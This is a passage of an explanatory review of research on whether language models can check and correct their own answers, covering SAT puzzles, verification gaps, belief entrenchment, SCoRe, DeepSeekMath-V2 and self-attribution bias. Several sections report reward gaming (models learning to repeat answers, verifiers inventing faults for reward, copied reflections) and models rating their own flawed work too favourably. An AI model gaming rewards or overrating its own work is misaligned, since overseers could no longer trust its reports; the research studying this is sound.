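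The clearest gains were on SAT problems, in which the model must set each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true. The formula is a list of clauses that each need at least one true part, so the model can check its answer one clause at a time. Revision raised accuracy from 34.6% to 65.0% for Mistral Large, from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro. On average, it removed about two-thirds of the initial errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro changed no right answers to wrong ones, and Mistral Large did so for only 6% of its right answers.

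Gains were smaller on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. All five models improved on its open-ended questions, by 1 to 12 points, but two got slightly worse on the multiple-choice ones. Stav and colleagues had two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate each type of task for how much reasoning it needed and how easily a solver could check the answer. The average gain correlated with ease of checking at 0.65 and with reasoning intensity at 0.54. Revision tended to have no effect or make results worse on tasks such as movie recommendation, which scored low on both.

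After revision, all five models scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, even though some abandoned most of their right answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 got only 11% right at first, then abandoned 77% of those answers. DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Large each abandoned 63% of theirs. Their scores still rose because about nine in ten of their first answers were wrong. The gains look more like the result of guessing again than of successful checking.

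In word games, which have no single right answer, the models sometimes replaced a good move for no clear reason. In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved slightly.

Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with voting or with a second independent attempt, so some of the gains may come from the extra computation. On SAT, the model changed few right answers to wrong ones. This is evidence that it actually checked its work, because a model that simply tried again would probably lose more of its right answers.

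### When the second attempt breaks the same rule

A task can have clear rules and still be hard to check. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested eight models on a task with explicit rules but almost unlimited possible answers. The models had to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test made of trick questions. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. A valid new question had to be clear and fairly simple, with a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and could not copy a published item.

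The models, which included OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, wrote 256 questions, of which 59 were valid. Three language models marked the questions, and a question failed if any of them objected. The model that wrote a failed question then explained the failure, wrote advice for itself, and tried again with that advice. This was not purely intrinsic self-correction, because the evaluators picked out the failures. The harm rate was zero by design, because only failed questions were retried.

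The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. Second attempts corrected about 44% of failures when the models had to find existing trick questions outside the test, but only about 13% when they had to invent questions. Among second attempts that failed, 85% broke the same rule as before. Weatherhead and colleagues estimated that chance alone would produce a rate of 75%, because a few kinds of failure were very common, so the excess was about 11 percentage points.

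A plain retry, in which the model was only told to replace the failed questions, did about as well as two of the three forms of written advice. The third, an explanation of the failure, did better overall, but the difference was not statistically significant in six of the eight models. This suggests that most of the improvement came from having another try. In one case, o4-mini chose a well-known puzzle about lily pads, incorrectly wrote that it was not part of the test, and chose it again on the second attempt with the same justification.

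The models' marking agreed only moderately with that of human graders, with a kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If an evaluator wrongly objected to one style of question, it could raise the same objection twice, which would inflate the repetition rate.

A model may also fail to write useful advice even when it knows the right answer. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave small models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) their own wrong reasoning and the correct answer, then asked them to write a hint that did not reveal the answer. When the models tried again with their own hints, accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 points, even though they retried only the questions they had got wrong. Longer hints tended to go with smaller gains, and many of them contained repetition or irrelevant text.

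### Do stronger models make deeper errors?

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, the strongest model corrected the smallest share of its errors, a result the paper calls the accuracy-correction paradox. The experiment used 500 of the harder GSM8K problems and sent only wrong answers back for revision. DeepSeek's chat model, the strongest, had 94% accuracy and corrected 5 of its 30 errors (16.7%). GPT-3.5 corrected 45 of 168 (26.8%), and Claude 3 Haiku corrected 43 of 148 (29.1%).

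The sample for DeepSeek is too small to establish a difference from GPT-3.5. If DeepSeek had corrected three more problems, the two would have matched. The 95% confidence intervals overlap widely, from 6% to 35% for DeepSeek and from 20% to 34% for GPT-3.5.

The gap was larger when the models had up to three rounds. GPT-3.5 corrected 67.9% of its errors and DeepSeek 20.0%, a difference too large to be explained by chance. But these figures come from whichever round had the highest correction rate, and an agent without an answer key could not know which round that was.

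The paper's explanation, that stronger models are left with harder mistakes, is based on a count of error types. It classes 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's as calculation errors, and treats the rest, misread problems and faulty reasoning, as deeper. But each model labelled its own errors, and no person checked the labels. DeepSeek's percentages also don't correspond to whole numbers out of 30, so the labels may cover only some of its errors.

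Claude's results count against this explanation. 63% of its errors were labeled as belonging to the supposedly deep categories, compared with 38% for GPT-3.5, yet it corrected a slightly larger share of its errors. The paper does not compare recovery rates for calculation errors and deep errors within each model, which would test the explanation directly.

The paper also states that hints about where an error was made every model worse. Its results show this for GPT-3.5 and Claude, but DeepSeek corrected eight errors with a hint and five without. The hints came from the models themselves and could be wrong.

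The counts from Stav and colleagues provide a separate test with newer models. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each model corrected on SAT and on the open-ended questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH).

| Model | SAT, first accuracy | SAT, errors corrected | BBEH, first accuracy | BBEH, errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 50% | 17.0% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 58% | 38.2% | 24% |
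| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 74% | 28.8% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 68% | 35.3% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 80.9% | 9% |

On SAT, stronger models generally corrected a larger share of their errors, contrary to the paradox. Gemini 3 Pro corrected 100% of its errors, but it made very few. On BBEH, the strongest model corrected the smallest share, as the paradox predicts, but the other four showed no clear trend.

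A simpler explanation fits both columns: a strong model's remaining errors are on the problems it finds hardest, and a second attempt will usually fail too unless the model can reliably check its answer. Many reasoning questions, unlike SAT, don't provide a reliable check. Some of the remaining errors may also be mistakes in the answer key, which review can't fix. An experimenter could separate these possibilities by comparing strong and weak models on problems that both got wrong, using labels from people.

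### Which models each result covers

The tests span about three years of model releases, and the models improved a great deal over that time.

| Study | Models | Result of revision |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, all in their 2023 versions | Losses on arithmetic and everyday knowledge |
| Stechly and colleagues | GPT-4 | Losses on most puzzles and plans |
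| Bohnet and colleagues | Models of 2024, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Large gains on plans with stated rules |
| *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* | GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and a DeepSeek chat model | 17% to 29% of errors corrected; harm not measured |
| Tie and colleagues | Nine models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-V3 | Gains or losses, depending on the method |
| Weatherhead and colleagues | Eight models, mostly from early 2025 | Some gains when told what failed, with frequent repetition |
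| Igitkhanian and Arakelyan | Small open-weight models of 2024 and 2025 | Small gains, even with the answer shown |
| Stav and colleagues | Mostly models of 2025 and early 2026 | Large gains on SAT, smaller or mixed elsewhere |

The claim that language models cannot correct themselves fits the models of 2023 fairly well but is too strong for later ones. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, makes the narrower claim that self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning without external grounding. Newer results are consistent with this. The gains appear mainly where a model can check an answer piece by piece against stated conditions, and results are much weaker where it has to judge its own reasoning as a whole.

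Newer models may also be better reviewers in general, but these studies can't establish that, because the tasks and prompts changed along with the models. The comparison with voting also needs repeating, because Huang and colleagues made it with GPT-3.5, and neither CorrectBench nor the 2026 task analysis made it with newer models. An experiment that gave a current model the same number of calls for revision and for voting, on both SAT and open-ended reasoning, would show whether revision improves its answers more than voting does.

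## Why checking can be easier than solving, and models trained to do it

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, which is why the models that Stav and colleagues tested corrected many of their SAT answers without any new facts. This difference is the best argument for self-correction, because a model that recognises good answers more reliably than it produces them can write several, check them and keep those that pass. Developers have also begun to train models to check answers.

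### What a closed loop can add

In intrinsic self-correction, everything a model writes depends on its parameters, the prompt and the random numbers that help pick its words. Let Y be the true answer, X the prompt and parameters, and Z the text of the review. The model computes Z from X, and the random numbers have nothing to do with Y, so a theorem called the data-processing inequality applies:

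I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X),

where I(A; B) is the amount by which knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. In plain words, rereading cannot tell a model anything about the world that was not already implicit in its prompt and parameters. An external signal can.

A model that has forgotten the date of a meeting can list every day of the year, but it can't tell which one is right. A Sudoku puzzle is different because the printed numbers determine the solution. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a puzzle on each independent attempt and can always tell whether a grid breaks the rules, then with twenty attempts at each puzzle it would solve about 88% of them (1 − 0.9²⁰).

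This is consistent with the inequality, which concerns what an observer with unlimited computing power could work out from X. Such an observer would know the solution as soon as it saw the puzzle, but a real model has to search for it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Kolter and Wilson, 2026) proposes a measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, and by that measure computation can create information. The objection that a closed loop adds no information therefore rules out recovering a forgotten fact, but not solving a problem whose answer follows from the question.

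A model may still fail to use the extra computation for checking. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) compares revision by models with revision by people and concludes that on objective tasks, asking a model to reconsider its own answer amounts to asking it to answer again. Without a check to choose between the two answers, there is no reason to expect the second to be better.

### The generation–verification gap

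Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model's own checking is worth. They had a model write 128 answers to each question and score every one, then kept the answers with good scores. The generation–verification gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all of them:

gap = J(f[w]) − J(f),

where f is the model's spread of answers, f[w] is the same spread after the scores have reweighted it, and J is average accuracy. For example, suppose 40% of a model's answers are right, and it accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Then 64% of the accepted answers are right, and the gap is 24 points. If the model accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero.

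The table shows results for three sizes of Qwen-2, an open-weight model family from Alibaba, on trivia questions and 4×4 Sudoku puzzles.

| Model size (parameters) | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap (points) | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

On trivia, the gap was close to zero at every model size. Song and colleagues had expected this, because judging an answer to a trivia question seems to take the same knowledge as giving it. On Sudoku, the largest model's checking almost tripled its accuracy, but the smaller models gained nothing. Checking a grid is easy compared with solving it but still takes several steps of reasoning, which the smaller models apparently could not carry out reliably.

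On GSM8K and MATH, the smallest models had a gap of zero or less under nearly every scoring method. Medium and large models had a positive gap if they reasoned before giving a score. When one model wrote the answers and another checked them, a stronger checker widened the gap and a stronger writer narrowed it, because a stronger writer's errors are harder to detect.

Song and colleagues also repeatedly trained each model on answers it had accepted. Within two or three rounds the gap had almost vanished, whatever the model's size. The answers also became less varied, so many attempts at a problem were less likely to include a right answer. The researchers suggest that the models could not recognise right answers that they rarely gave, and so settled on wrong ones. All these models date from 2024 or earlier and had no training in following instructions, so the figures are a poor guide to current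 models.

### Recognising a fact without recalling it

A person who cannot remember a name may still pick it out of a list, and language models show the same pattern. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open-weight models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. After further training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the old ones collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly.

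Current commercial models show a similar difference. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When the researchers proposed a score, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If it checked a right score and a wrong score for the same game, it would accept only the right one in about 70% of cases and only the wrong one in 2.4%. In the remaining cases it would accept both or neither. Checking can therefore help when a model recalls a fact unreliably.

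More reasoning did not noticeably improve recall or the overall accuracy of the checks. This fits the difference between checking a Sudoku solution and checking a forgotten date, since extra computation cannot supply a missing fact.

The researchers supplied the wrong scores in this experiment. A model may find its own wrong answer harder to reject, because it already found that answer plausible. That could help explain why Song and colleagues, whose models judged their own answers, found almost no gap on trivia. Checking also failed after Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a changed fact. The models gave the new answer but confirmed both the new and the old one. An agent that checks figures from memory could likewise confirm an outdated one.

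### Beliefs that move in a predictable direction

Extra reasoning can also make a model more certain without making it more accurate. A test from probability theory can detect this even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose a forecaster always starts at 70% and, after thinking it over, ends at 80%. The forecaster could have said 80% at the start. For a rational reasoner,

E[later belief | present belief = p] = p.

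New evidence or a new calculation may change the belief a lot, but the reasoner should not be able to predict the direction. A sequence of beliefs with this property is called a martingale.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied this test to six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models forecast events, discussed contested opinions from a Reddit forum, and decided whether a conference should accept a paper. A separate judge model read the reasoning and rated the belief it expressed from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted the line

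change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant.

The slope M is the Martingale Score, which should be zero for a rational reasoner. A positive score means high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, a pattern He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

For ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instruction. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. These effects are small per step of reasoning but can add up. With a score of 0.1, the gap between beliefs of 0.3 and 0.8 grows from 0.5 to 0.55 after one step and, if this continued, would reach about 0.8 after five.

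Telling the models to think critically hardly helped. The average score was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 without any. When two copies of a model debated a forecast, no score differed significantly from zero, but debates on the other two subjects often gave positive scores.

A positive score alone does not show that the later belief is worse, because a model may begin too cautiously and then move to a better estimate. Telling the two cases apart requires comparing the beliefs with what happened. In forecasting, combinations with scores further from zero tended to give less accurate predictions. At a score of about 0.04, step-by-step reasoning did worse than answering 50% every time. He and colleagues did not establish the same link for paper decisions, whose outcomes they consider noisy.

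The judge's errors are unlikely to have caused the positive scores. If the judge accidentally rates an early belief too high, the next rating will probably be lower, which pushes the score below zero. But the study covered older models and did not systematically examine those trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. The models also couldn't search for new evidence, so the study shows what happens when a model reasons over the material it already has.

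### Training a model to revise

Reinforcement learning has a model try a task, scores the result, and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, used it to teach Google's Gemini models to revise their answers. Before this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of problems from the MATH set on its first attempt and 41.4% on its second.

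They first tried showing the model examples of successful corrections. The best result was a gain of 1.8 points from the second attempt. The examples contained the original model's mistakes, but the trained model made different ones and corrected those less well. It also learned to leave most answers alone. (Ordinary fine-tuning offers little practice in correction. In four datasets for chat models that *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) examined, the median example contained none of the words that usually mark one.)

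Ordinary reinforcement learning did not solve the problem either. A model can earn full reward by learning to correct its mistakes, or by getting the first answer right and repeating it. In practice, the models learned to repeat. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained in two stages, a method they call SCoRe:

1. They rewarded correct second attempts and penalised the model if its first attempts drifted away from those of the original model. It therefore still had mistakes to practise on.
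2. They rewarded both attempts and added a bonus of α × (r₂ − r₁) to the second, where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correction earns α, spoiling a right answer costs α, and no change earns nothing extra.

The table gives results for MATH and for the programming problems in HumanEval, where the trained model was the older Gemini 1.0 Pro. The recovery and harm rates are calculated from the published shares of answers that changed.

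| Test | First attempt | Second attempt | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
| MATH, after SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 15% | 2% |
| HumanEval, before training | 53.7% | 56.7% | 17% | 9% |
| HumanEval, after SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 32% | 6% |

On MATH, the biggest change was that the model stopped changing right answers to wrong ones. Kumar and colleagues report a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, but most of that came from eliminating an 11.2-point loss, and the remaining 4.4 points were a net gain. On HumanEval, the rate at which the model fixed wrong answers almost doubled, which is better evidence that it learned to repair its work.

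They also compared revision with voting, which most studies of prompted revision don't do. With 32 solutions per problem, voting over separate solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Using half of the 32 for first attempts and half for revisions of those attempts, then voting, raised it by 10.5 points. For this trained model, at least, revising improved accuracy more than making the same number of fresh attempts.

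The reward came from a program outside the model, which compared each mathematical answer with a key and ran tests on each piece of code. The model has no key once it is in use, but training has already changed its parameters based on thousands of these outside results. This is compatible with the data-processing inequality because the model now starts with information from those results.

Kumar and colleagues trained models for only one round of revision, and repetition returns in another form when there are more rounds. Du, Xue and colleagues (2026) found in *Escaping the Echo Trap* that models trained to reflect over several turns tend to repeat earlier reflections because doing so preserves their reward. Once training has reinforced this copying, the models stop trying new strategies.

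Du and colleagues blame GRPO, a common training method that gives one reward to a whole trajectory. If the final answer is right, a copied reflection gets the same credit as the one that found the mistake. They instead arrange the attempts as a tree, whose branches share their earlier steps, so it is easier to tell which later step changed the result. They report less copying and better results on several benchmarks. An outside reward is therefore not enough to teach useful review if it cannot distinguish reflections that helped from those that did not.

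### Training a prover to judge its own proofs

An answer key is little use for a mathematical proof, because a proof can reach a true conclusion through faulty reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to judge the reasoning itself. Before this training, their proof-writing model tended to declare its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. It could repair a proof once the verifier had pointed out the faults, so the weak point was its judgement of its own work. The training had four main parts:

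1. The team collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors and 0 for a fatally flawed one. A verifier model then learned to list a proof's faults and predict its score. Its reward was highest when its score matched the expert's.
2. A verifier could earn full reward by giving the right score and inventing the faults. Mathematicians therefore also scored the verifier's reports, and the team used those scores to train a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the alleged faults exist and justify the score. With the meta-verifier's verdict in the reward, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier.
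3. The prover learned to write a proof followed by a review of it. The verifier's score for the proof made up 76% of the reward. The other 24% depended on whether the prover's own score agreed with the verifier's and whether its review was accurate.
4. As the prover improved, its proofs became harder to judge, so the team used them to train the verifier further. At first people labelled these proofs with help from the models. In the last two rounds the labels came from many verifier reports, which the meta-verifier checked, with no human labelling.

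The weights in the third step reward the prover for reviewing its own proof accurately. If the verifier gives a proof 0, a prover that reports the failure and describes the faults accurately receives 0.24, while one that claims the proof is perfect receives nothing. For a proof worth 0.5, an honest review brings the total to 0.62, and a claim of perfection brings it to at most 0.50. Only a correct proof with an accurate review can receive 1. The prover therefore gets the highest reward by finding and repairing as many faults as it can before it finishes.

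In use, the prover reviewed its own proofs and revised them until it gave itself a perfect score or ran out of attempts. On problems from the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, proof quality rose substantially as the team allowed more rounds, up to eight. When the prover chose the proof it scored highest out of 32, its choices were much better than the average. But the final verifier graded this experiment, and the prover had learned from verifiers in the same series, so it may have learned to miss the same errors they do.

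The competition results are stronger evidence because mathematicians graded the proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. It used far more computation for these problems, starting with 64 proofs per problem and 64 reviews of each proof, then refining the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. On problems it did not fully solve, it usually identified the real faults in its own proofs.

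This is the clearest evidence that a model can learn to review its own work in natural language, without a program to check each step as in formal proof projects run by agents. The ability still began with the judgement of outside experts, who scored both the proofs and the reviews used to train the first verifier. Shao and colleagues also checked that the later automatic labels agreed with expert opinion. A developer who wanted the same result for business plans or web research would need experts who could agree on what counts as a fault.

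### What reasoning models do after their first answer

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 learn to reason at length before they answer. Training typically has the model write long solutions, compares only the final answers with a key, and makes the solutions with correct answers more likely. It does not reward individual reflections, but the models often write "Wait" and go back over their work.

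In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what these reflections achieve, using 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models. Another model marked every point in each solution where a possible final answer appeared. Over 90% of the reflections between successive answers left the answer unchanged, and usually under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the total and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

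Reinforcement learning also did little to improve these later reflections. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after this training. For the 7-billion-parameter model, first-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points, while the contribution of later reflections rose by 0.1 points. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the increases were 4.6 and 0.3 points.

They then fine-tuned two smaller models on solutions with different numbers of reflections. Training on six reflections per solution instead of one raised accuracy by about 4 points, almost entirely because the models' first answers were more often correct. Varying the share of training solutions that contained a successful correction, from none to all, did not clearly change how often the models corrected themselves.

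The figure of 2% understates how useful review was, because most reflections followed an answer that was already right. When Kang and colleagues stopped the model Qwen3-8B as soon as a detector found its first answer, its average accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 84.7% when it continued. The extra reasoning therefore removed about a fifth of the errors, although the detector may have caused some of the difference by stopping the model too early.

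Their count also leaves out mistakes that a model corrects before giving its first answer. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) looks at corrections anywhere in a solution. It calls a correction reactive if it follows a visible error, such as a contradiction or a failed check, and proactive if the model goes back without a visible error.

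They used GPT-5 as the judge to count solutions in which a model went wrong, corrected course and reached the right answer. Six ordinary models did this in fewer than 1% of 4,800 solutions each, almost always after a visible error. Four reasoning models produced between 622 and 755 such solutions each, and 22% to 35% of these corrections were proactive. If training teaches a model to correct itself while it works through a problem, the benefit will appear in Kang and colleagues' figures as a better first answer.

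On average, only 24% of proactive doubts arose in reasoning that had gone wrong. Kim and colleagues argue that these doubts are still useful, because a solution can go wrong without producing a contradiction, and nothing else would then prompt the model to recheck its earlier steps.

To test this, the researchers cut off failed solutions by two ordinary models, added a short expression of doubt such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the models continue. About 15% of these solutions then reached the right answer. When the researchers cut solutions off near the end and added nothing, almost none did. But they used only failed solutions, so the experiment cannot show how many right answers the same words would have changed to wrong ones.

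They also fine-tuned models on 800 of the models' own correct solutions, written without expressions of doubt. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's score fell from 80% to 43%, or from 24 correct answers to 13. The drop suggests that expressing doubt had helped the model solve problems, though the fine-tuning may also have led it to reason less.

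Kim and colleagues offer a proof that occasional doubt is enough to lead a model to the right answer. The proof assumes that every expression of doubt reduces the model's uncertainty by at least a fixed amount while much uncertainty remains. It also concerns the model's uncertainty, and a model can be certain of a wrong answer. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

Newer models may correct many of their errors before anyone asks for a review. Stav and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason Google's Gemini 3 Pro gained little from reviewing its answers to difficult reasoning questions. They also offer a simpler explanation, that it had fewer errors to correct. None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026.

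The counts by Kang and by Kim also come from mathematics, where the problem contains everything needed to find the answer. An agent may instead be wrong about whether a file was saved or a message arrived. It cannot settle that by reasoning more, but it can be prompted to check if it doubts its belief at the right time.

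## Why a model overlooks errors in its own work

Language models often continue from their own mistakes without correcting them. A model may lack the knowledge or skill to recognise an error, in which case it would miss the same error in anyone's work. Or it may be able to recognise the error elsewhere but overlook it in its own output. In that case, a developer may be able to help just by changing how they present the work to the model for review.

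### Errors in another model's reasoning

In 2023, models seemed to overlook errors mainly because they lacked the ability to find them. Tyen and colleagues collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically. Human annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the first mistake was. GPT-4, the best of five models, was right about its location for only 52.9% of the solutions.

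Tyen and colleagues tested whether PaLM 2 could repair a mistake without having to find it first. They told the model which step of its own solution was wrong, and it replaced that step and continued from there. Depending on the task, this corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, compared with 5% to 22% when the model restarted from a random step. They concluded that finding mistakes was the main bottleneck. They also simulated less reliable information about where the mistake was. On most tasks, this information had to be right about 60 to 70% of the time before the share of wrong answers corrected exceeded the share of right answers spoiled.

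GPT-4 reviewed PaLM 2's solutions, so leniency towards its own work cannot explain its poor result. Tyen and colleagues left open whether models judge their own reasoning differently from another model's.

Newer models are much better at this test. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) repeated it with models trained to reason at length. OpenAI's o3 located the first mistake in 64% to 92% of solutions, depending on the task, while GPT-4 had found it in 17% to 62% when it judged each solution as a whole. Inability to find mistakes is now a much weaker explanation for failed reviews on simple tasks like these.

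### The same error in two places

A chat model receives text in labelled turns, which separate the user's words from its own. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Ken Tsui, an independent researcher, used these turns to test whether a model misses an error because it lacks the necessary knowledge or because it fails to use it. Tsui planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own turn, then let the model continue. A model that corrects the error in one place but not the other must have the necessary knowledge.

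Tsui tested 14 open-weight models, none trained to reason at length, on three sets of errors: 286 trivial questions with wrong answers (such as 1 + 1 = 3), 1,313 GSM8K problems into which GPT-4.1 had inserted a mistake, and 448 harder mathematics problems with mistakes that language models had actually made. The table shows how often, on average, the models reached the right answer despite the error.

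| Questions | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's turn | Error in the model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − P(right | error in the model's turn) / P(right | error in the user's message),

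where P is the share of questions that the model ends up answering correctly. For example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which Tsui tested separately, reached the right answer to 99.7% of the trivial questions when the error came from the user and 42.7% when it was in the model's turn. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 57%. The average for the 14 models was 64.5%.

The blind spot is a ratio, so it can be large even when a model can rarely fix the error wherever it appears. Llama-3.1-8B solved 18.1% of the harder problems when the error came from the user and 2.0% when it was in the model's own turn. Its blind spot was therefore 89%, although it failed on more than four-fifths of these problems in both cases.

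The two conditions also differ in whether the model has to continue. It has to reply to a user's message, but it can stop after an error in its own turn. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of this difference from that of the apparent author, and so describes the cause as "conversational role" rather than authorship.

The last column of the table shows the effect of adding "Wait" after the error in the model's turn. The word doesn't indicate what is wrong, yet adding it removed 89.3% of the blind spot on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. This is strong evidence that the models had an ability they were not using. It is less useful as advice for building agents because Tsui, like Kim and colleagues, added words of doubt only to faulty work, so their effect on right answers is unknown.

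Tsui attributes the blind spot to the scarcity of corrections in the usual training data for chat models. By contrast, words such as "Wait" or "However" appear 30 times in the median example of one large dataset written by reasoning models, and 170 times in the median example of another. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these datasets, and the blind spot on the three test sets fell by 76%, even though over 98% of the examples were not about mathematics.

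Most of this reduction in the blind spot was real improvement. On the GSM8K problems, the model's accuracy after an error in its own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. But its accuracy after a user's error fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which also made the blind spot smaller. If that accuracy had stayed at 65.2%, the remaining blind spot would have been 44% instead of 35%.

### How many natural errors a change of role can rescue

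The 64.5% figure comes from planted errors, so it does not mean that models could fix that share of the mistakes they normally make. Tsui also tested natural errors, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model received its own uncorrected mistakes, presented as if they came from the user. It reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the source of the problems. For one source, leaving out two collections of especially hard problems raised the range to 10.5%–12.5%.

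Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. Some of these successes may have been new attempts that happened to be correct.

In roughly nine cases out of ten, changing the apparent author did not lead the model to correct its answer. The most likely reason is that a model's own errors tend to occur on problems it finds hard, while a planted error can appear in a problem it finds easy. Larger models may catch more of their errors this way, but the test did not include any.

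### Pointing out an error and getting the answer right

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and asked it to audit that reasoning. In other versions, they added an exact copy of the claim, labelled as a user's message, a tool's output or a note from memory. They counted how often the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one label raised this rate significantly, with the best label adding between 23 and 93 percentage points. Each combination had only 30 tasks, all of them tasks on which the model had at first let the error pass.

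A second copy might help just by drawing attention to the claim. In a test of this explanation, repeating the claim inside the reasoning of Qwen2.5-72B raised the share by only 7 points, while labelling the copy as a memory raised it by 53 points. Warning the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors made it less likely to identify the mistake.

Yet the new labels did not significantly change how often the final answer was right. The models often recalculated correctly without mentioning the false claim. This may also explain why Claude 3 Haiku corrected more of its errors than it detected in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*. Correcting an error without mentioning it is enough for a single arithmetic question, but it leaves the false claim in the agent's record.

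In another experiment, the label did affect the answer. On problems that Qwen2.5-72B had previously solved, it adopted a false claim planted in its own reasoning about 83% of the time, but adopted the same claim from an outside source at most 3.3% of the time. The label may have had more effect here because the outside claim did not also appear in the model's reasoning. When the claim was in a memory note, adding a one-sentence instruction to trust the note without checking raised adoption from 3.3% to 70%.

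### Judging code just after writing it

These experiments used planted errors that the model had not written. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) instead tested models on work they had just produced. The models wrote patches (changes to a program's code) for real software issues from the SWE-bench benchmark. They rated each patch for correctness, and the benchmark's tests determined whether it worked.

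The researchers measured how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones with a statistic called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Suppose we pick one passing patch and one failing patch at random. Then

AUROC = P(passing patch has the higher rating) + ½ × P(ratings are equal).

Random ratings give an AUROC of 0.5, and ratings that put every passing patch above every failing one give 1. When the model rated its patch in a fresh context, with no record of having written it, the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch in its next turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same response. The chance of rating a failing patch above a passing one rose from about 1% in a fresh context to about 8% in the next turn and 11% in the same response.

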